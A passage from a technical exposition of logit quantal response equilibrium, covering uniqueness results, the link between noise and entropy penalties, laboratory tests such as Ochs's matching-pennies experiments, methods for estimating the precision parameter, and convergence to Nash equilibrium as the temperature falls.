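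Here is a game that does. Take Matching Pennies with stakes of 1, where Row wins if the coins match, and give Column a third option, Pass, after which nobody wins anything. In every Nash equilibrium Row plays heads half the time. Column must play heads and tails equally often but may pass as often as it likes, so there is a whole continuum of Nash equilibria, running from never passing to always passing. The logit equilibrium is the same at every τ > 0: Row mixes evenly, and Column plays each of its three options with probability 1/3. (Which Nash equilibrium the logit equilibria approach in general is a question for a later section.)

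The regularised value of this game is τ(log 2 − log 3), or −0.405 at τ = 1, although neither player has an advantage in the original game. Column benefits because it can spread its probability over three actions, while Row has only two. The regularised value is therefore a good approximation to the original game's value only when τ is small.

The uniqueness result also covers networks of players. In a zero-sum polymatrix game, each player occupies a node of a network and plays a two-player game with every neighbour, using the same strategy in all of them. The payoffs of all the players sum to zero. Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, note that, unlike in two-player zero-sum games, a player's payoff can differ between Nash equilibria, and combining players' strategies from different equilibria may not produce an equilibrium.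 They prove that the logit equilibrium is nonetheless unique if every player has a positive temperature. The players' temperatures may differ, and the payoffs need only sum to zero after we multiply each player's by a positive constant.

With more than two players, no single function is maximised by one side and minimised by the other, so the proof returns to KL divergence. Let x and y be two logit equilibria, and let each player mix its strategies from x and y equally. Because every payoff comes from pairs of players, the total payoff at this midpoint is a quarter of the sum of four totals: the total at x, the total at y, and two cross totals. One cross total adds up what each player gets by using its strategy from x while the others use theirs from y, and the other swaps x and y. The totals at x, at y and at the midpoint are all zero, so the cross totals sum to zero. The right-hand side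 of the KL equation in the previous section is made up of these four totals, so it is zero and x = y.

### Potential games

Uniqueness does not extend to games in which players' interests coincide. In a potential game, a single function Φ of the whole profile tracks everybody's incentives: whenever one player deviates alone, that player's payoff changes by exactly as much as Φ does. If all players receive the same payoff, that payoff is itself a potential. Cen, Chen and Chi (2022), in *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games*, show that the regularised game has a potential too,

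Φ_τ(x) = Φ(x) + τ Σ_i H(x_i),

since a player who deviates alone changes only one of the entropies. Every profile that maximises Φ_τ is a logit equilibrium.

The two-action coordination game in the previous section shows why there can be several logit equilibria. Both players earn 1 if they match, so Φ is the probability of a match. At τ = 0.25, uniform play gives Φ_τ = 0.847, while the profile in which both choose the first action with probability 0.979 gives 1.010. Uniform play is still a logit equilibrium because neither player can raise Φ_τ by moving alone, but Φ_τ would rise if both shifted towards the same action. This is possible because the regularised potential is strictly concave in each player's own strategy but not in all the strategies together. Let m be the probability of the first action minus that of the second. If both players shift from uniform play to the same small m,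 the match probability adds m²/2 to Φ_τ and the two entropies subtract about τm². The extra equilibria disappear once τ reaches 1/2, where the loss in entropy is large enough to offset the gain in match probability.

### Turning noise into a penalty

Random Gumbel shocks and a fixed entropy bonus lead to the same softmax, and the agreement is not special to Gumbel shocks.

With two actions we can see the connection directly. Let G be the distribution function of the second shock minus the first. The player picks the first action when that difference is at most v(1) − v(2), which happens with probability

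p = G(v(1) − v(2)).

Now consider a player who chooses p directly and pays a penalty V(p), maximising p v(1) + (1 − p) v(2) − V(p). The optimal p satisfies V′(p) = v(1) − v(2). The two players behave identically if V′ is the inverse of G. For the logit, G(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d/τ)), so V′(p) = τ log(p/(1 − p)), and integrating this gives

V(p) = τ [p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)],

which is minus τ times the entropy. Normal shocks lead to a different penalty by the same route.

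Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, prove the general result for shocks that have a positive density everywhere and make the choice probabilities vary smoothly with payoffs. The shocks may be correlated and need not share a distribution. For any such shocks, there is a convex penalty V such that the choice probabilities maximise x · v − V(x) for every payoff vector v. The penalty becomes infinitely steep as any choice probability approaches zero.

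The proof begins with a symmetry. A small rise in the payoff of action b takes probability from action a only in cases where the two were almost tied for first place. A small rise in a's payoff takes probability from b in those same cases. The two effects are therefore equal, and a smooth set of responses with this symmetry is always the gradient of some function W. Here W(v) is the expected perceived payoff of the action that looks best. Hofbauer and Sandholm show that W is convex, apart from shifts that raise all payoffs equally, and obtain the penalty from it by a standard operation, the Legendre transform:

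V(x) = max over v of [x · v − W(v)].

For Gumbel shocks with their mean subtracted, W(v) is τ log Σ exp(v(a)/τ), the same expression as the maximum above, and V is −τ times the entropy. For other shocks, −V takes the place of the entropy term. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) uses the term "generalized entropy" for −V.

The entropy bonus is the average shock attached to the action a player picks, which is positive because actions with favourable shocks are more likely to look best. At equilibrium in the running example, Row's chosen action appears to be worth 2.929 on average, but Row's expected payoff is 2.591, so the entropy bonus is 0.338. If the shocks are real but private influences on Row's preferences, Row enjoys the whole 2.929. If they are misjudgements, Row's payoff is on average 0.338 lower than it appeared.

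### Penalties that no noise can produce

The converse of Hofbauer and Sandholm's theorem holds with two actions, where any convex penalty that is steep at the edges corresponds to some distribution of shocks. It fails with more actions because shocks then put extra restrictions on behaviour. Raising the payoff of action b must lower the probability of every other action a, and this fall must become smaller when the payoff of a third action c rises. Similar conditions with alternating signs apply to larger groups of actions.

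The logarithmic penalty, −τ Σ log x(a), which Harsanyi studied in 1973, breaks these conditions. The same Lagrange argument as before gives

x(a) = τ / (c − v(a)),

with c chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that with four or more actions no shocks lead to this rule. Differentiating the formula shows where it fails. If a fourth action has nearly all the probability, raising c's payoff makes a lose more, not less, when b improves.

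Other penalties allow two actions to be complements, so that improving one makes the other more likely. *Perturbed utility Markovian traffic equilibrium* (2026), a study of how travellers choose routes, points out that no additive shocks can do this. Penalties are therefore a strictly more general way to describe behaviour than additive noise.

Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2014), in *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization*, develop the general theory of penalties. They require a penalty to be continuous and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least some fixed amount everywhere, which guarantees a unique and continuous response to any payoff vector. They do not require it to be steep at the edges. Their main example without steepness is the quadratic penalty (τ/2) Σ x(a)². It leads to the mixed strategy closest to the vector v/τ, and this strategy can give some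 actions a probability of exactly zero. (Statisticians know the rule as sparsemax, and *Fenchel-Young Estimators of Perturbed Utility Models* (2026) traces the zeros to the finite slope of the penalty at the edge.)

The following table compares the probability of the worse of two actions under the three penalties at τ = 1.

| Payoff disadvantage | Entropy | Logarithmic | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
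| 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.438 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.293 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.090 | 0 |

Under entropy, the probability of a large mistake falls exponentially with the payoff loss. Under the logarithmic penalty, it falls only in proportion to one over the loss, and under the quadratic penalty, it is zero once the loss reaches τ. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm find that when players apply these rules to their accumulated payoffs, strictly dominated actions die out exponentially under entropy, more slowly under the logarithmic penalty, and in finite time under the quadratic penalty. The choice of penalty also affects which Nash equilibrium the players approach as τ falls.

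Entropy does have one property that sets it apart. Suppose an action's probability is proportional to a weight w(v(a)) that depends only on its own payoff. Both noise and penalties require the symmetry described above, and for this rule the symmetry reduces to

w(v(a)) w′(v(b)) = w(v(b)) w′(v(a)).

The ratio w′/w must therefore be the same at every payoff, so w is exponential and the rule is the logit. Hofbauer and Sandholm use this argument to show that the logit is the only rule of its type that either kind of perturbation can produce. For the same reason, no additive shocks produce the power rule, whose weights are v(a)^(1/τ).

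### Two readings of the temperature

On one reading, τ describes the players, who are noisy or find it hard to be precise. Few people value entropy for its own sake, but we can restate the bonus as a penalty. The entropy of a mix over m actions is log m minus its KL divergence from uniform play, so maximising payoff plus τH is the same, up to a constant, as maximising payoff minus τ times that divergence. At equilibrium in the running example, Row accepts a penalty of 0.355 to raise its expected payoff from the 1.752 it would get by tossing a coin to 2.591. *Penalty-regulated dynamics and robust learning procedures in games* (2013) calls this kind of penalty a "control cost".

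On the other reading, τ is a tool that an analyst chooses to help solve a game, whether or not it has real players and even if they are perfectly rational. The entropy term makes best responses unique and smooth, and it keeps an algorithm away from the edges of the strategy space, where it could get stuck. Leonardos and colleagues describe both readings. Cen and colleagues use the second, setting τ small enough that the logit equilibrium is close to a Nash equilibrium and computing the logit equilibrium instead. As τ shrinks, their bound on the number of steps needed to get within a fixed distance of the logit equilibrium grows as 1/τ².

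The readings share a formula but differ on what counts as an error. Someone modelling noisy players treats Row's 0.894 in the running example as a prediction to test by experiment. An analyst using τ as a tool treats it as a poor approximation to the Nash equilibrium's 0.5, and should lower τ because Column could gain 0.247 in the original game by always playing R.

The first reading also requires measuring τ, which is impossible if the payoffs are unknown too. Virk and colleagues explain that a careful player in a game with low stakes looks exactly like a careless one in a game with high stakes. They resolve the ambiguity by assuming that the overall size of the payoffs is known. If the assumed size is wrong by some factor, the estimate of τ is wrong by the same factor, but the estimated relative sizes of the payoffs are still correct. When play is exactly uniform, the method cannot recover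 τ, because every value of τ fits a game in which all actions earn the same. An experimenter who pays participants according to a known table avoids most of this difficulty and can estimate τ in units of money.

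## Does quantal response equilibrium describe how players behave?

We can separate the two concepts by changing a single payoff. Let Row's prize at (T,L) be X instead of 9. Row is indifferent when Xq = 1 − q, so in the Nash equilibrium Column plays L with probability 1/(X + 1), while Row plays T half the time whatever the prize. In a logit equilibrium Row plays T more often as the prize grows. Experimenters call this the own-payoff effect. At τ = 1 the predictions are:

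| Prize X | Nash: T | Nash: L | Logit: T | Logit: L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.722 | 0.391 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.894 | 0.313 |

### Ochs's experiment

The economist Jack Ochs ran these three games in a 1995 experiment, and the running example is the one with a prize of 9. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) describe the design in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*. Sixteen people played each game, keeping the role of Row or Column for 56 to 64 rounds and meeting a randomly chosen opponent in each round. Ochs paid them in lottery tickets for a cash prize. In theory, even a person who dislikes risk values each ticket equally, so this method should make people treat the payoffs as the theory assumes.

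Row players chose T more often when the prize was larger, which contradicts Nash equilibrium and agrees with QRE. Whether the size of the effect also agrees depends on λ, which nobody knew in advance. McKelvey and Palfrey therefore estimated it by maximum likelihood, choosing the λ whose equilibrium gives the observed choices the highest probability. They divided 52 rounds of the game with a prize of 4 into four blocks and fitted each separately. Bland and Turocy later reproduced the estimates:

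| Rounds | Observed T | Observed L | Fitted T | Fitted L | Fitted λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 0.527 | 0.366 | 0.615 | 0.383 | 1.856 |
| 17–32 | 0.573 | 0.393 | 0.610 | 0.405 | 1.568 |
| 33–48 | 0.610 | 0.302 | 0.614 | 0.301 | 3.306 |
| 49–52 | 0.455 | 0.285 | 0.500 | 0.200 | ∞ |

In the first 32 rounds, the Nash equilibrium gives the observed choices a lower probability than two fair coins would, because it predicts that Column plays L only one time in five. The logit equilibrium gives the observed choices a higher probability than the coins would in both blocks, and in the third block it matches both frequencies almost exactly.

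The infinite λ estimated for the last block is weak evidence of convergence to Nash equilibrium, partly because it comes from only four rounds. Every logit equilibrium of this game has Row playing T at least half the time, but Row played it 45.5% of the time. No λ can reproduce that frequency, and the estimate is infinite because the closest point on the logit curve was its Nash end. Players were still making mistakes, since Row chose B more often than T even though Column played L 28.5% of the time, which made T worth 1.14 to Row and B only 0.715.

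These values of λ are per US cent at 1982 prices. Ochs gave the two roles different exchange rates so that they would earn about the same. A unit in the payoff table was worth 0.28 cents to Row and 1.11 cents to Column, so a shared λ of 1.856 corresponds to a temperature of 1.93 for Row and 0.48 for Column in table units.

In their 2018 primer, Goeree and colleagues report a similar experiment with two games. The first is the running example with 1 added to every payoff, which changes neither kind of equilibrium. The second cuts Row's 10 at (T,L) to 10/9. In the Nash equilibrium, Row plays T half the time in both games, while Column plays L with probability 0.1 in the first and 0.9 in the second. In the first game, Row chose T significantly more than half the time and Column chose R significantly less than 90% of the time. With a single λ fitted to both games, the logit equilibrium differs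 from the Nash equilibrium in the same direction as the data for each player, but it doesn't match the data exactly.

### Can it fit anything?

By 2004, fits like these had persuaded Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong that QRE should replace Nash equilibrium as the standard benchmark. Haile and colleagues quote them and ask how much a good fit proves. Nash equilibrium is the special case of QRE without noise, so adding a noise parameter cannot make the fit worse. Haile and colleagues prove that if the modeller can also choose the distribution of the noise, QRE can fit the data from any one game perfectly.

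The earlier example of their theorem gave the two actions very different shocks, but the result also holds when both shocks have the same distribution. For instance, suppose that in the running example Row plays T 20% of the time and Column plays L half the time. Row's expected payoff is then 4.5 from T and 0.5 from B, yet Row plays B 80% of the time.

Let T's shock be uniform between −12.5 and 12.5. B's shock is T's plus 5, minus 25 if the sum exceeds 12.5, so it has the same distribution as T's. The subtraction happens one time in five. Otherwise B's shock is 5 higher than T's, which outweighs the payoff difference of 4, and Row plays B. For Column, L is worth 0.8 and R 0.2. Let L's shock be uniform between −1 and 1, and let R's be L's plus 1, minus 2 if the sum exceeds 1. Column then plays each action half the time. All four shocks average zero, and the profile is a structural QRE.

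The example requires B's shock to depend on T's, so that B's is larger four times out of five. If the shocks are independent as well as identically distributed (i.i.d.), each is equally likely to be larger, and the action with the higher expected payoff is chosen with a probability of at least one half. Every application that Haile and colleagues knew of had used i.i.d. shocks. They say that any test of QRE also tests the assumptions about the shocks, and that their theorem is not an objection to QRE itself.

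Goeree and colleagues answer in the primer that i.i.d. noise is already very restrictive, since it can produce at most 1/K! of all profiles when a player has K actions, which is half for two actions and less than 1% for five. The regularity axioms impose similar restrictions without modelling shocks. How strong a test these restrictions allow depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always gives a higher payoff, i.i.d. noise can produce any cooperation rate below one half, so an experiment with a single such game hardly tests the theory. Testing several games with the same λ is much more demanding.

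### A game that i.i.d. noise cannot explain

Goeree and colleagues (2002) designed a game to separate noise from risk aversion. Each player has a safe action, T for Row and L for Column, and a risky one that can pay 370 cents or 10 cents.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
| **B** | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

In the Nash equilibrium, Row plays T with probability 0.53 and Column plays R with probability 0.53. In any QRE with i.i.d. noise, Column must play R at least half the time. If Column played R less often, B would earn Row more than T, so Row would play T less than half the time. R would then earn Column more than L, so Column would play R at least half the time, which is a contradiction.

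Across six sessions with a total of 68 participants, Column players chose R only 35% of the time, and L was the majority choice in every session. Quantal response equilibrium with i.i.d. noise therefore failed here for every value of λ and every shape of the noise distribution.

The researchers then replaced each money payoff x with a utility of x^(1−r), where r = 0 means no risk aversion and a larger r means more. This makes the safe actions more attractive, and the model fits. Adding a parameter after a model fails is a reason for suspicion, but there is independent evidence for this one. The same participants also made ten choices between a safe lottery and a risky one built from the game's payoffs. Those choices give an r of about 0.31, compared with 0.44 from the game.

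Risk aversion also improves the fit to Ochs's data. With a single λ for all three of his games, the model predicts too strong an own-payoff effect, and Row players behave as if they undervalued the large prize. Adding r, estimated at 0.42, corrects this. The lottery tickets should have prevented risk aversion from affecting play. The researchers conclude that the tickets did not work, but r may also reflect some other reason why people undervalue a large prize.

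### One λ for several games

In the running example at τ = 1, multiplying all payoffs by four would lower Row's logit probability of T from 0.894 to 0.742 and Column's probability of L from 0.313 to 0.126, just as quartering the temperature would. McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey tested this kind of prediction at Caltech in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (1999). Their Game A is the running example with payoffs ten times as large, in cents. Game B multiplies Column's payoffs in Game A by four, Game C multiplies both players' by four, and Game D is Game A with a smaller prize. The observed frequencies are simple averages over sessions of 12 people.

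| Game | Row's payoffs at (T,L), (B,R) | Column's winning payoff | Nash T, L | Observed T, L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 10 | 10 | 0.5, 0.1 | 0.642, 0.227 |
| B | 90, 10 | 40 | 0.5, 0.1 | 0.630, 0.245 |
| C | 360, 40 | 40 | 0.5, 0.1 | 0.593, 0.255 |
| D | 40, 10 | 10 | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.550, 0.325 |

The own-payoff effect appears again, since Row played T more often in Game A than in Game D and more than half the time in both. The effect of scale does not appear, since Column should have played L less often in Game C than in Game A but played it slightly more often.

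McKelvey and colleagues found that the data fit significantly better if players differ in their precision. Goeree and colleagues (2002) show that risk aversion can also account for the data. With a risk-aversion parameter r of 0.43 and the same temperature in both games, the logit equilibria of Games B and C nearly coincide. The estimates of r are almost identical across the three sets of experiments (0.42, 0.44 and 0.43), but the fitted temperatures, which measure noise, vary widely (0.010, 0.150 and 0.042). The researchers suspect that differences in payoff scales, participants and procedures caused the variation in temperature.

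A λ estimated from one experiment can still predict behaviour well in another. In the primer, Goeree and colleagues describe a pricing game in which two firms each choose a price between 60 and 160. The firm with the lower price sells one unit. The other sells a smaller quantity α and has to match the lower price. Undercutting is always profitable, so the only Nash equilibrium is a price of 60, whatever α is. In the laboratory, the average price was just under 70 when α was 0.2, and 121 when α was 0.8 and the higher-priced firm lost little. Using a λ estimated earlier from a different experiment, the logit model gives averages of 78 and 128. Noise moves the model's average price well above the equilibrium because a firm that expects its rival to price a little high has less reason to price low, and this feeds back until both prices are far from 60.

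In the volunteer's dilemma, also in the primer, everyone in a group earns 0.8 if at least one person volunteers, and volunteering costs 0.2. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, people volunteer so much less in larger groups that the chance of getting no volunteer rises from 12.5% in a group of three to 22% in a group of twelve. In the experiment, that chance fell steadily over this range. Under QRE it should eventually fall, because volunteering never leaves a player more than 0.2 worse off than not volunteering. At any fixed λ, each person therefore volunteers with at least some minimum probability (about 0.1 at the fitted value), so in a large enough group somebody almost certainly volunteers.

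### Two ways to estimate λ

McKelvey and Palfrey's method requires solving for the equilibrium at many values of λ, which becomes slow in large games. In *Doing statistical game theory* (2016), Turocy put the practical limit at about 100 strategies in total. Patrick Bajari and Ali Hortaçsu proposed a shortcut in 2005. Players in a QRE have correct beliefs, so the observed frequencies of play should be good estimates of what each player expects the others to do. The analyst computes each action's payoff against these frequencies, treats the payoffs as fixed, and picks the λ whose softmax responses best match the choices. This avoids solving for an equilibrium and is easy to compute even with thousands of strategies.

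Bland and Turocy prove that the two methods agree if the observed frequencies are exactly a logit equilibrium. The methods sometimes disagree badly in Ochs's game with a prize of 4.

| Rounds | λ from solving for equilibrium | λ from observed payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 1.856 | 1.007 |
| 17–32 | 1.568 | 1.518 |
| 33–48 | 3.306 | 3.344 |
| 49–52 | ∞ | 0 |

For the last four rounds, one method gives an estimate of perfect precision, while the shortcut gives λ = 0, which means coin-tossing. The shortcut chooses the λ at which the softmax responses would earn the same total payoff as the players did. In those rounds Row mostly played B when T was better, and Column mostly played R when L was better. Both earned less than they would have by tossing a coin, and no positive λ gives so low a total. Bland and Turocy show that the shortcut can return zero arbitrarily close to the Nash equilibrium.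 It does so if Row plays T slightly less than half the time and Column plays L slightly more than one time in five, however small the deviations.

The shortcut fixes the expected payoffs, so Row's choices no longer affect Column's incentives, and each player faces a separate decision problem instead of a game. An analyst who uses it and finds a low λ can't tell whether the players were careless or the fixed payoffs were inaccurate.

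The error is smaller when the data come from a logit equilibrium. Turocy simulated 100 data sets of 50 plays each from Ochs's game with a true λ of 1.5. Solving for the equilibrium gave an average estimate of 1.50. The shortcut gave an average of 1.35 and the lower estimate in 86 data sets. Both estimates varied across data sets far more than they differed from each other, with a standard deviation of 0.78 and values ranging from 0 to more than 5. Fifty plays of a game with two actions per player are too few to estimate λ precisely by any method.

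### Separating λ from the payoffs

All of these estimates assume that the experimenter knows the payoffs. Virk and colleagues pointed out that an experimenter who doesn't know them can't distinguish a careful player with little at stake from a careless one with a lot at stake.

Knowing one player's payoffs can be enough to fix the scale, λ. Suppose an observer sees Row play T with probability 0.894 and Column play L with probability 0.313, and knows every payoff except Row's prize X. Column's log odds on R are 0.786, and R is worth 0.788 more to Column than L, so λ is about 1. Row's log odds on T are 2.13. With the same λ for Row, X·0.313 − 0.687 = 2.13, so X is about 9.

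The calculation assumes that Row and Column have the same λ. If Row's λ is half of Column's, the observer still estimates a λ of 1 from Column's choices and concludes that the prize is 9, but the true prize is about 15.8.

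## Does QRE become Nash equilibrium as the temperature falls to zero?

If logit equilibria converge to a profile as the temperature falls to zero, that profile is a Nash equilibrium, as McKelvey and Palfrey proved in their 1995 paper. However, some games have Nash equilibria that no sequence of logit equilibria approaches.

### The limit theorem

Let τ_1, τ_2, ... be temperatures that tend to zero, and let xⁿ be a logit equilibrium at temperature τ_n. By the theorem, if the profiles xⁿ converge to a profile x*, then x* is a Nash equilibrium.

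The proof needs only the softmax ratio. Suppose x* is not a Nash equilibrium. Then some player i plays an action a with positive probability in x* although another action b earns more, say by an amount d. Expected payoffs vary continuously with the profile, so once xⁿ is close enough to x*, b earns at least d/2 more than a against xⁿ too. Since no probability exceeds 1,

x_iⁿ(a) ≤ x_iⁿ(a) / x_iⁿ(b) ≤ exp(−d / (2τ_n)).

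The right-hand side tends to zero as τ_n does. So x* gives a probability zero, which contradicts the assumption that player i plays it.

A sequence of logit equilibria need not converge as the temperature falls to zero, because a game can have several at each temperature and the sequence may switch between them. But the set of strategy profiles is closed and bounded, so every sequence has a convergent subsequence, and by the theorem its limit is a Nash equilibrium. Since Brouwer's theorem guarantees a logit equilibrium at every temperature, at least one Nash equilibrium must exist as a limit of logit equilibria, which gives another proof of Nash's existence theorem.

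It also follows that for any chosen distance there is a temperature below which every logit equilibrium lies within that distance of some Nash equilibrium. The theorem does not specify this temperature, which varies a great deal from game to game.

### Nash equilibria that no logit equilibrium approaches

Matching Pennies with Pass has a continuum of Nash equilibria, but only one of them is a limit of logit equilibria as the temperature falls to zero. In the logit equilibrium, Column passes with probability 1/3 at every temperature, so the limit is the Nash equilibrium in which Column passes with that probability.

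Kets and Voorneveld (2007), in *Congestion, equilibrium and learning*, analyse a game in which three players each choose one of two options and prefer the less crowded one. A player who shares an option with one other gets a payoff of 0, and a player alone on an option gets 1 more than a player who shares it with both others. In one Nash equilibrium, all three choose by tossing a fair coin. In the others, one player takes the first option, another takes the second, and the third can do anything, since the third ends up in a pair either way. Kets and Voorneveld prove that, of these others, the logit equilibria can approach only those in which the third player chooses the first option with probability 0, 1/2 or 1.

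To see why, suppose Ann almost always takes the first option, Bob almost always takes the second, and Carol takes the first with probability r. Ann's option then earns her about 1 − r more than the other one would, and Bob's earns him about r more, so their probabilities of a mistake are about exp(−(1 − r)/τ) and exp(−r/τ). Carol's payoff advantage from the first option is Ann's mistake probability minus Bob's. If r were 0.3 at τ = 0.05, this advantage would be about −0.0025. Dividing by τ gives log odds of −0.05, so Carol's softmax response would be 0.49, not 0.3. At lower temperatures the response is even closer to 1/2. Ann or Bob errs often enough to move Carol's response well away from 1/2 only when r is near 0 or 1.

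A small change in payoffs can turn a Nash equilibrium that logit equilibria don't approach into a logit equilibrium. If every player uses every action in a Nash equilibrium x, each player's actions have equal expected payoffs. Adding τ log x_i(a) to player i's payoff for each action a therefore makes the softmax response exactly x_i. For example, Matching Pennies with Pass has a Nash equilibrium in which Column passes 80% of the time and plays heads and tails 10% each. A bonus of τ log 8 for passing makes this a logit equilibrium. At τ = 0.01, a bonus of 0.021 raises Column's probability of passing from 1/3 to 0.8.

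Solan and Solan (2019) prove the general result in *Logit Equilibrium as an Approximation of Nash Equilibrium*. For any tolerance and any fixed set of players and actions, there is a temperature below which every Nash equilibrium of every game is within that tolerance of a logit equilibrium of some game whose payoffs are also within that tolerance of the original's. The original game itself may not have a logit equilibrium that close.

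Other smooth response rules also leave out some Nash equilibria. Velez and Brown (2023), in *The Foundations of Empirical Equilibrium*, study the Nash equilibria that regular QRE can approach as players become more sophisticated. These too form a refinement, or selection, of the Nash equilibria. The next section covers which of these equilibria the logit rule reaches from uniform play.

### The running example at low temperatures

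The running example has a single Nash equilibrium, so its logit equilibria must approach it as the temperature falls.

| τ | p (Row plays T) | q (Column plays L) | R's payoff minus L's | The same, divided by τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.894 | 0.313 | 0.787 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.861 | 0.191 | 0.721 | 1.44 |
| 0.2 | 0.702 | 0.117 | 0.404 | 2.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.607 | 0.104 | 0.215 | 2.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.511 | 0.100 | 0.022 | 2.20 |
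| Nash | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | |

Column's probability of L falls steadily as the temperature drops, but Row's probability of T rises from 0.510 at τ = 100 to a peak of about 0.896 near τ = 0.9, then returns to 1/2. At high temperatures Row hardly responds to payoffs. As the noise falls, Row takes advantage of Column's frequent use of L, until Column responds precisely enough to remove that opportunity. Bland and Turocy describe the same U-shaped path in Ochs's game with a prize of 4. Lower noise can therefore move one player's strategy away from its Nash value over a wide range of temperatures before bringing it back.

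One point on the path has an exact form. Bland and Turocy note that in the game with a prize of 4, p = 5/7 and q = 2/7 is exactly a logit equilibrium at a suitable temperature. To find the corresponding point here, look for a profile in which Row plays T as often as Column plays R, so p = 1 − q. The two players then have the same log odds, and a shared τ requires them to face the same payoff difference:

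10q − 1 = 2p − 1.

The solution is p = 5/6, q = 1/6. The payoff difference is 2/3 and the odds are 5 to 1, so τ = (2/3)/log 5, or about 0.414. You can check this point by hand, and it fits between the rows for τ = 0.5 and τ = 0.2.

### Play does not become uniform over the best actions

At low temperatures, players do not necessarily spread probability evenly over their best actions, although it is a common mistake to think they do. Pham, Tran and colleagues (2026) define the logit QRE in *EvoQRE*, a method for simulating human drivers, and remark that as λ grows, each agent's strategy converges to the uniform distribution over the actions with the highest expected payoff. In the running example, both of Column's actions are best at the Nash equilibrium, so the remark would put the limit at q = 1/2. Row would then always play T, which is far from a Nash equilibrium. Read more literally, the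 remark would put the limit at q = 0, because R is Column's only best action at every positive temperature, and this limit is also wrong.

When a player's payoffs are fixed, the logit response approaches a uniform distribution over the best actions as the temperature τ falls to zero, because actions with equal payoffs have equal probability at every temperature and the probability of any worse action vanishes. Cianfanelli and Como (2023), in *On the Stability of the Logit Dynamics in Population Games*, correctly state this limit for the logit response with everybody's behaviour held fixed.

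In equilibrium, the expected payoffs change with the temperature τ. Column's two actions tie in the limit, but R is slightly better at every positive temperature. Column's log odds on R equal R's payoff advantage divided by τ. The advantage and τ both tend to zero, but their ratio tends to log 9, or 2.197, as the last column of the table shows, so in the limit Column plays R nine times as often as L. Row's log odds also equal a payoff difference divided by τ, but that ratio tends to zero, so Row's limit is an even mix. The same happens to Carol in the minority game when she approaches 1/2. With two actions, the limit is uniform when the payoff difference vanishes faster than τ.

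Osawa (2026), in *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion*, recalls that a logit equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of a game with distorted payoffs, in which each action earns its ordinary payoff minus τ times the log of its own probability. The distortion acts as a bonus that is larger for rarer actions. At τ = 0.01, Column's ordinary payoffs are 0.489 from L and 0.511 from R, and bonuses of 0.023 and 0.001 bring both to 0.512. As τ falls, the bonuses shrink, and the gap between the ordinary payoffs shrinks in proportion.

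### Strict equilibria: an exponentially small error

A Nash equilibrium is strict if every player would do worse by unilaterally switching to any other action. Strict equilibria are always pure, and nearby logit equilibria converge to them very quickly as the temperature falls. The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest case, and Goeree and colleagues study it with the payoffs from a 1993 experiment by James Andreoni and John Miller.

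| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 7, 7 | 0, 12 |
| **Defect** | 12, 0 | 4, 4 |

Defecting earns 5 more than cooperating if the other player cooperates and 4 more if the other defects. If the other player cooperates with probability c, the advantage is 4 + c. In the logit equilibrium both players cooperate with the same probability,

c = 1 / (1 + exp((4 + c)/τ)).

The solution is c = 0.159 at λ = 0.4 (τ = 2.5), 0.0177 at τ = 1, and 0.0003 at τ = 0.5. At λ = 4 (τ = 0.25), a player cooperates about once in nine million plays. Once c is small, the 4 dominates and c is close to exp(−4/τ).

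Let Δ be the payoff that a player loses by making the best available deviation from a strict equilibrium. At a low temperature τ, that player's probability of error is close to exp(−Δ/τ) times the number of deviations that tie for best. The player with the smallest Δ has the largest error, which determines how fast the whole profile converges to the equilibrium.

Every strict equilibrium is the limit of logit equilibria as the temperature τ falls to zero. Let Δ be the smallest loss any player takes by deviating alone from the strict equilibrium, and consider all profiles in which each player plays the equilibrium action with probability at least 1 − δ. If δ is small enough, the equilibrium action earns every player at least Δ/2 more than any other action at these profiles. With m actions, the softmax response puts total probability at most (m − 1) exp(−Δ/(2τ)) on the other actions, which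 is below δ when τ is low. The softmax response therefore maps this set of profiles into itself, and Brouwer's theorem gives a logit equilibrium inside it. Since δ can be as small as we like, these logit equilibria approach the strict equilibrium. Cianfanelli and Como also prove that in games between large populations, the nearby logit equilibria form a curve, and at low noise a population that starts slightly off the curve returns to it.

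Strict equilibria are stable because players react little to one another near them. The derivative of a softmax probability x with respect to the payoff advantage Δ is x(1 − x)/τ. Near a strict equilibrium this is about exp(−Δ/τ)/τ, which tends to zero as τ falls because the exponential shrinks faster than 1/τ grows. In the prisoner's dilemma, the derivative is 0.0007 at τ = 0.5 and less than one millionth at τ = 0.25. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) obtains the same two factors for agents who respond to their neighbours in a network. Repeated responses near a strict equilibrium therefore contract, and more strongly at lower temperatures.

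Logit equilibria cannot approach a pure profile faster than exponentially in 1/τ. Gemp and colleagues show that if payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and each player has at most m actions, every action has a probability of at least exp(−1/τ)/m in any logit equilibrium. The bound follows from the softmax formula, because an action's probability is lowest when it earns 0 and all the others earn 1.

### Mixed equilibria: an error proportional to τ

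Mixed equilibria are slower because the players have to maintain the payoff differences that keep their mixtures uneven. In the running example, the two equilibrium conditions in logarithmic form are

2p − 1 = τ log((1 − q)/q),

10q − 1 = τ log(p/(1 − p)).

As τ tends to zero, q tends to 1/10 and the logarithm in the first equation tends to log 9. So

p ≈ 1/2 + (log 9 / 2) τ ≈ 0.5 + 1.10τ.

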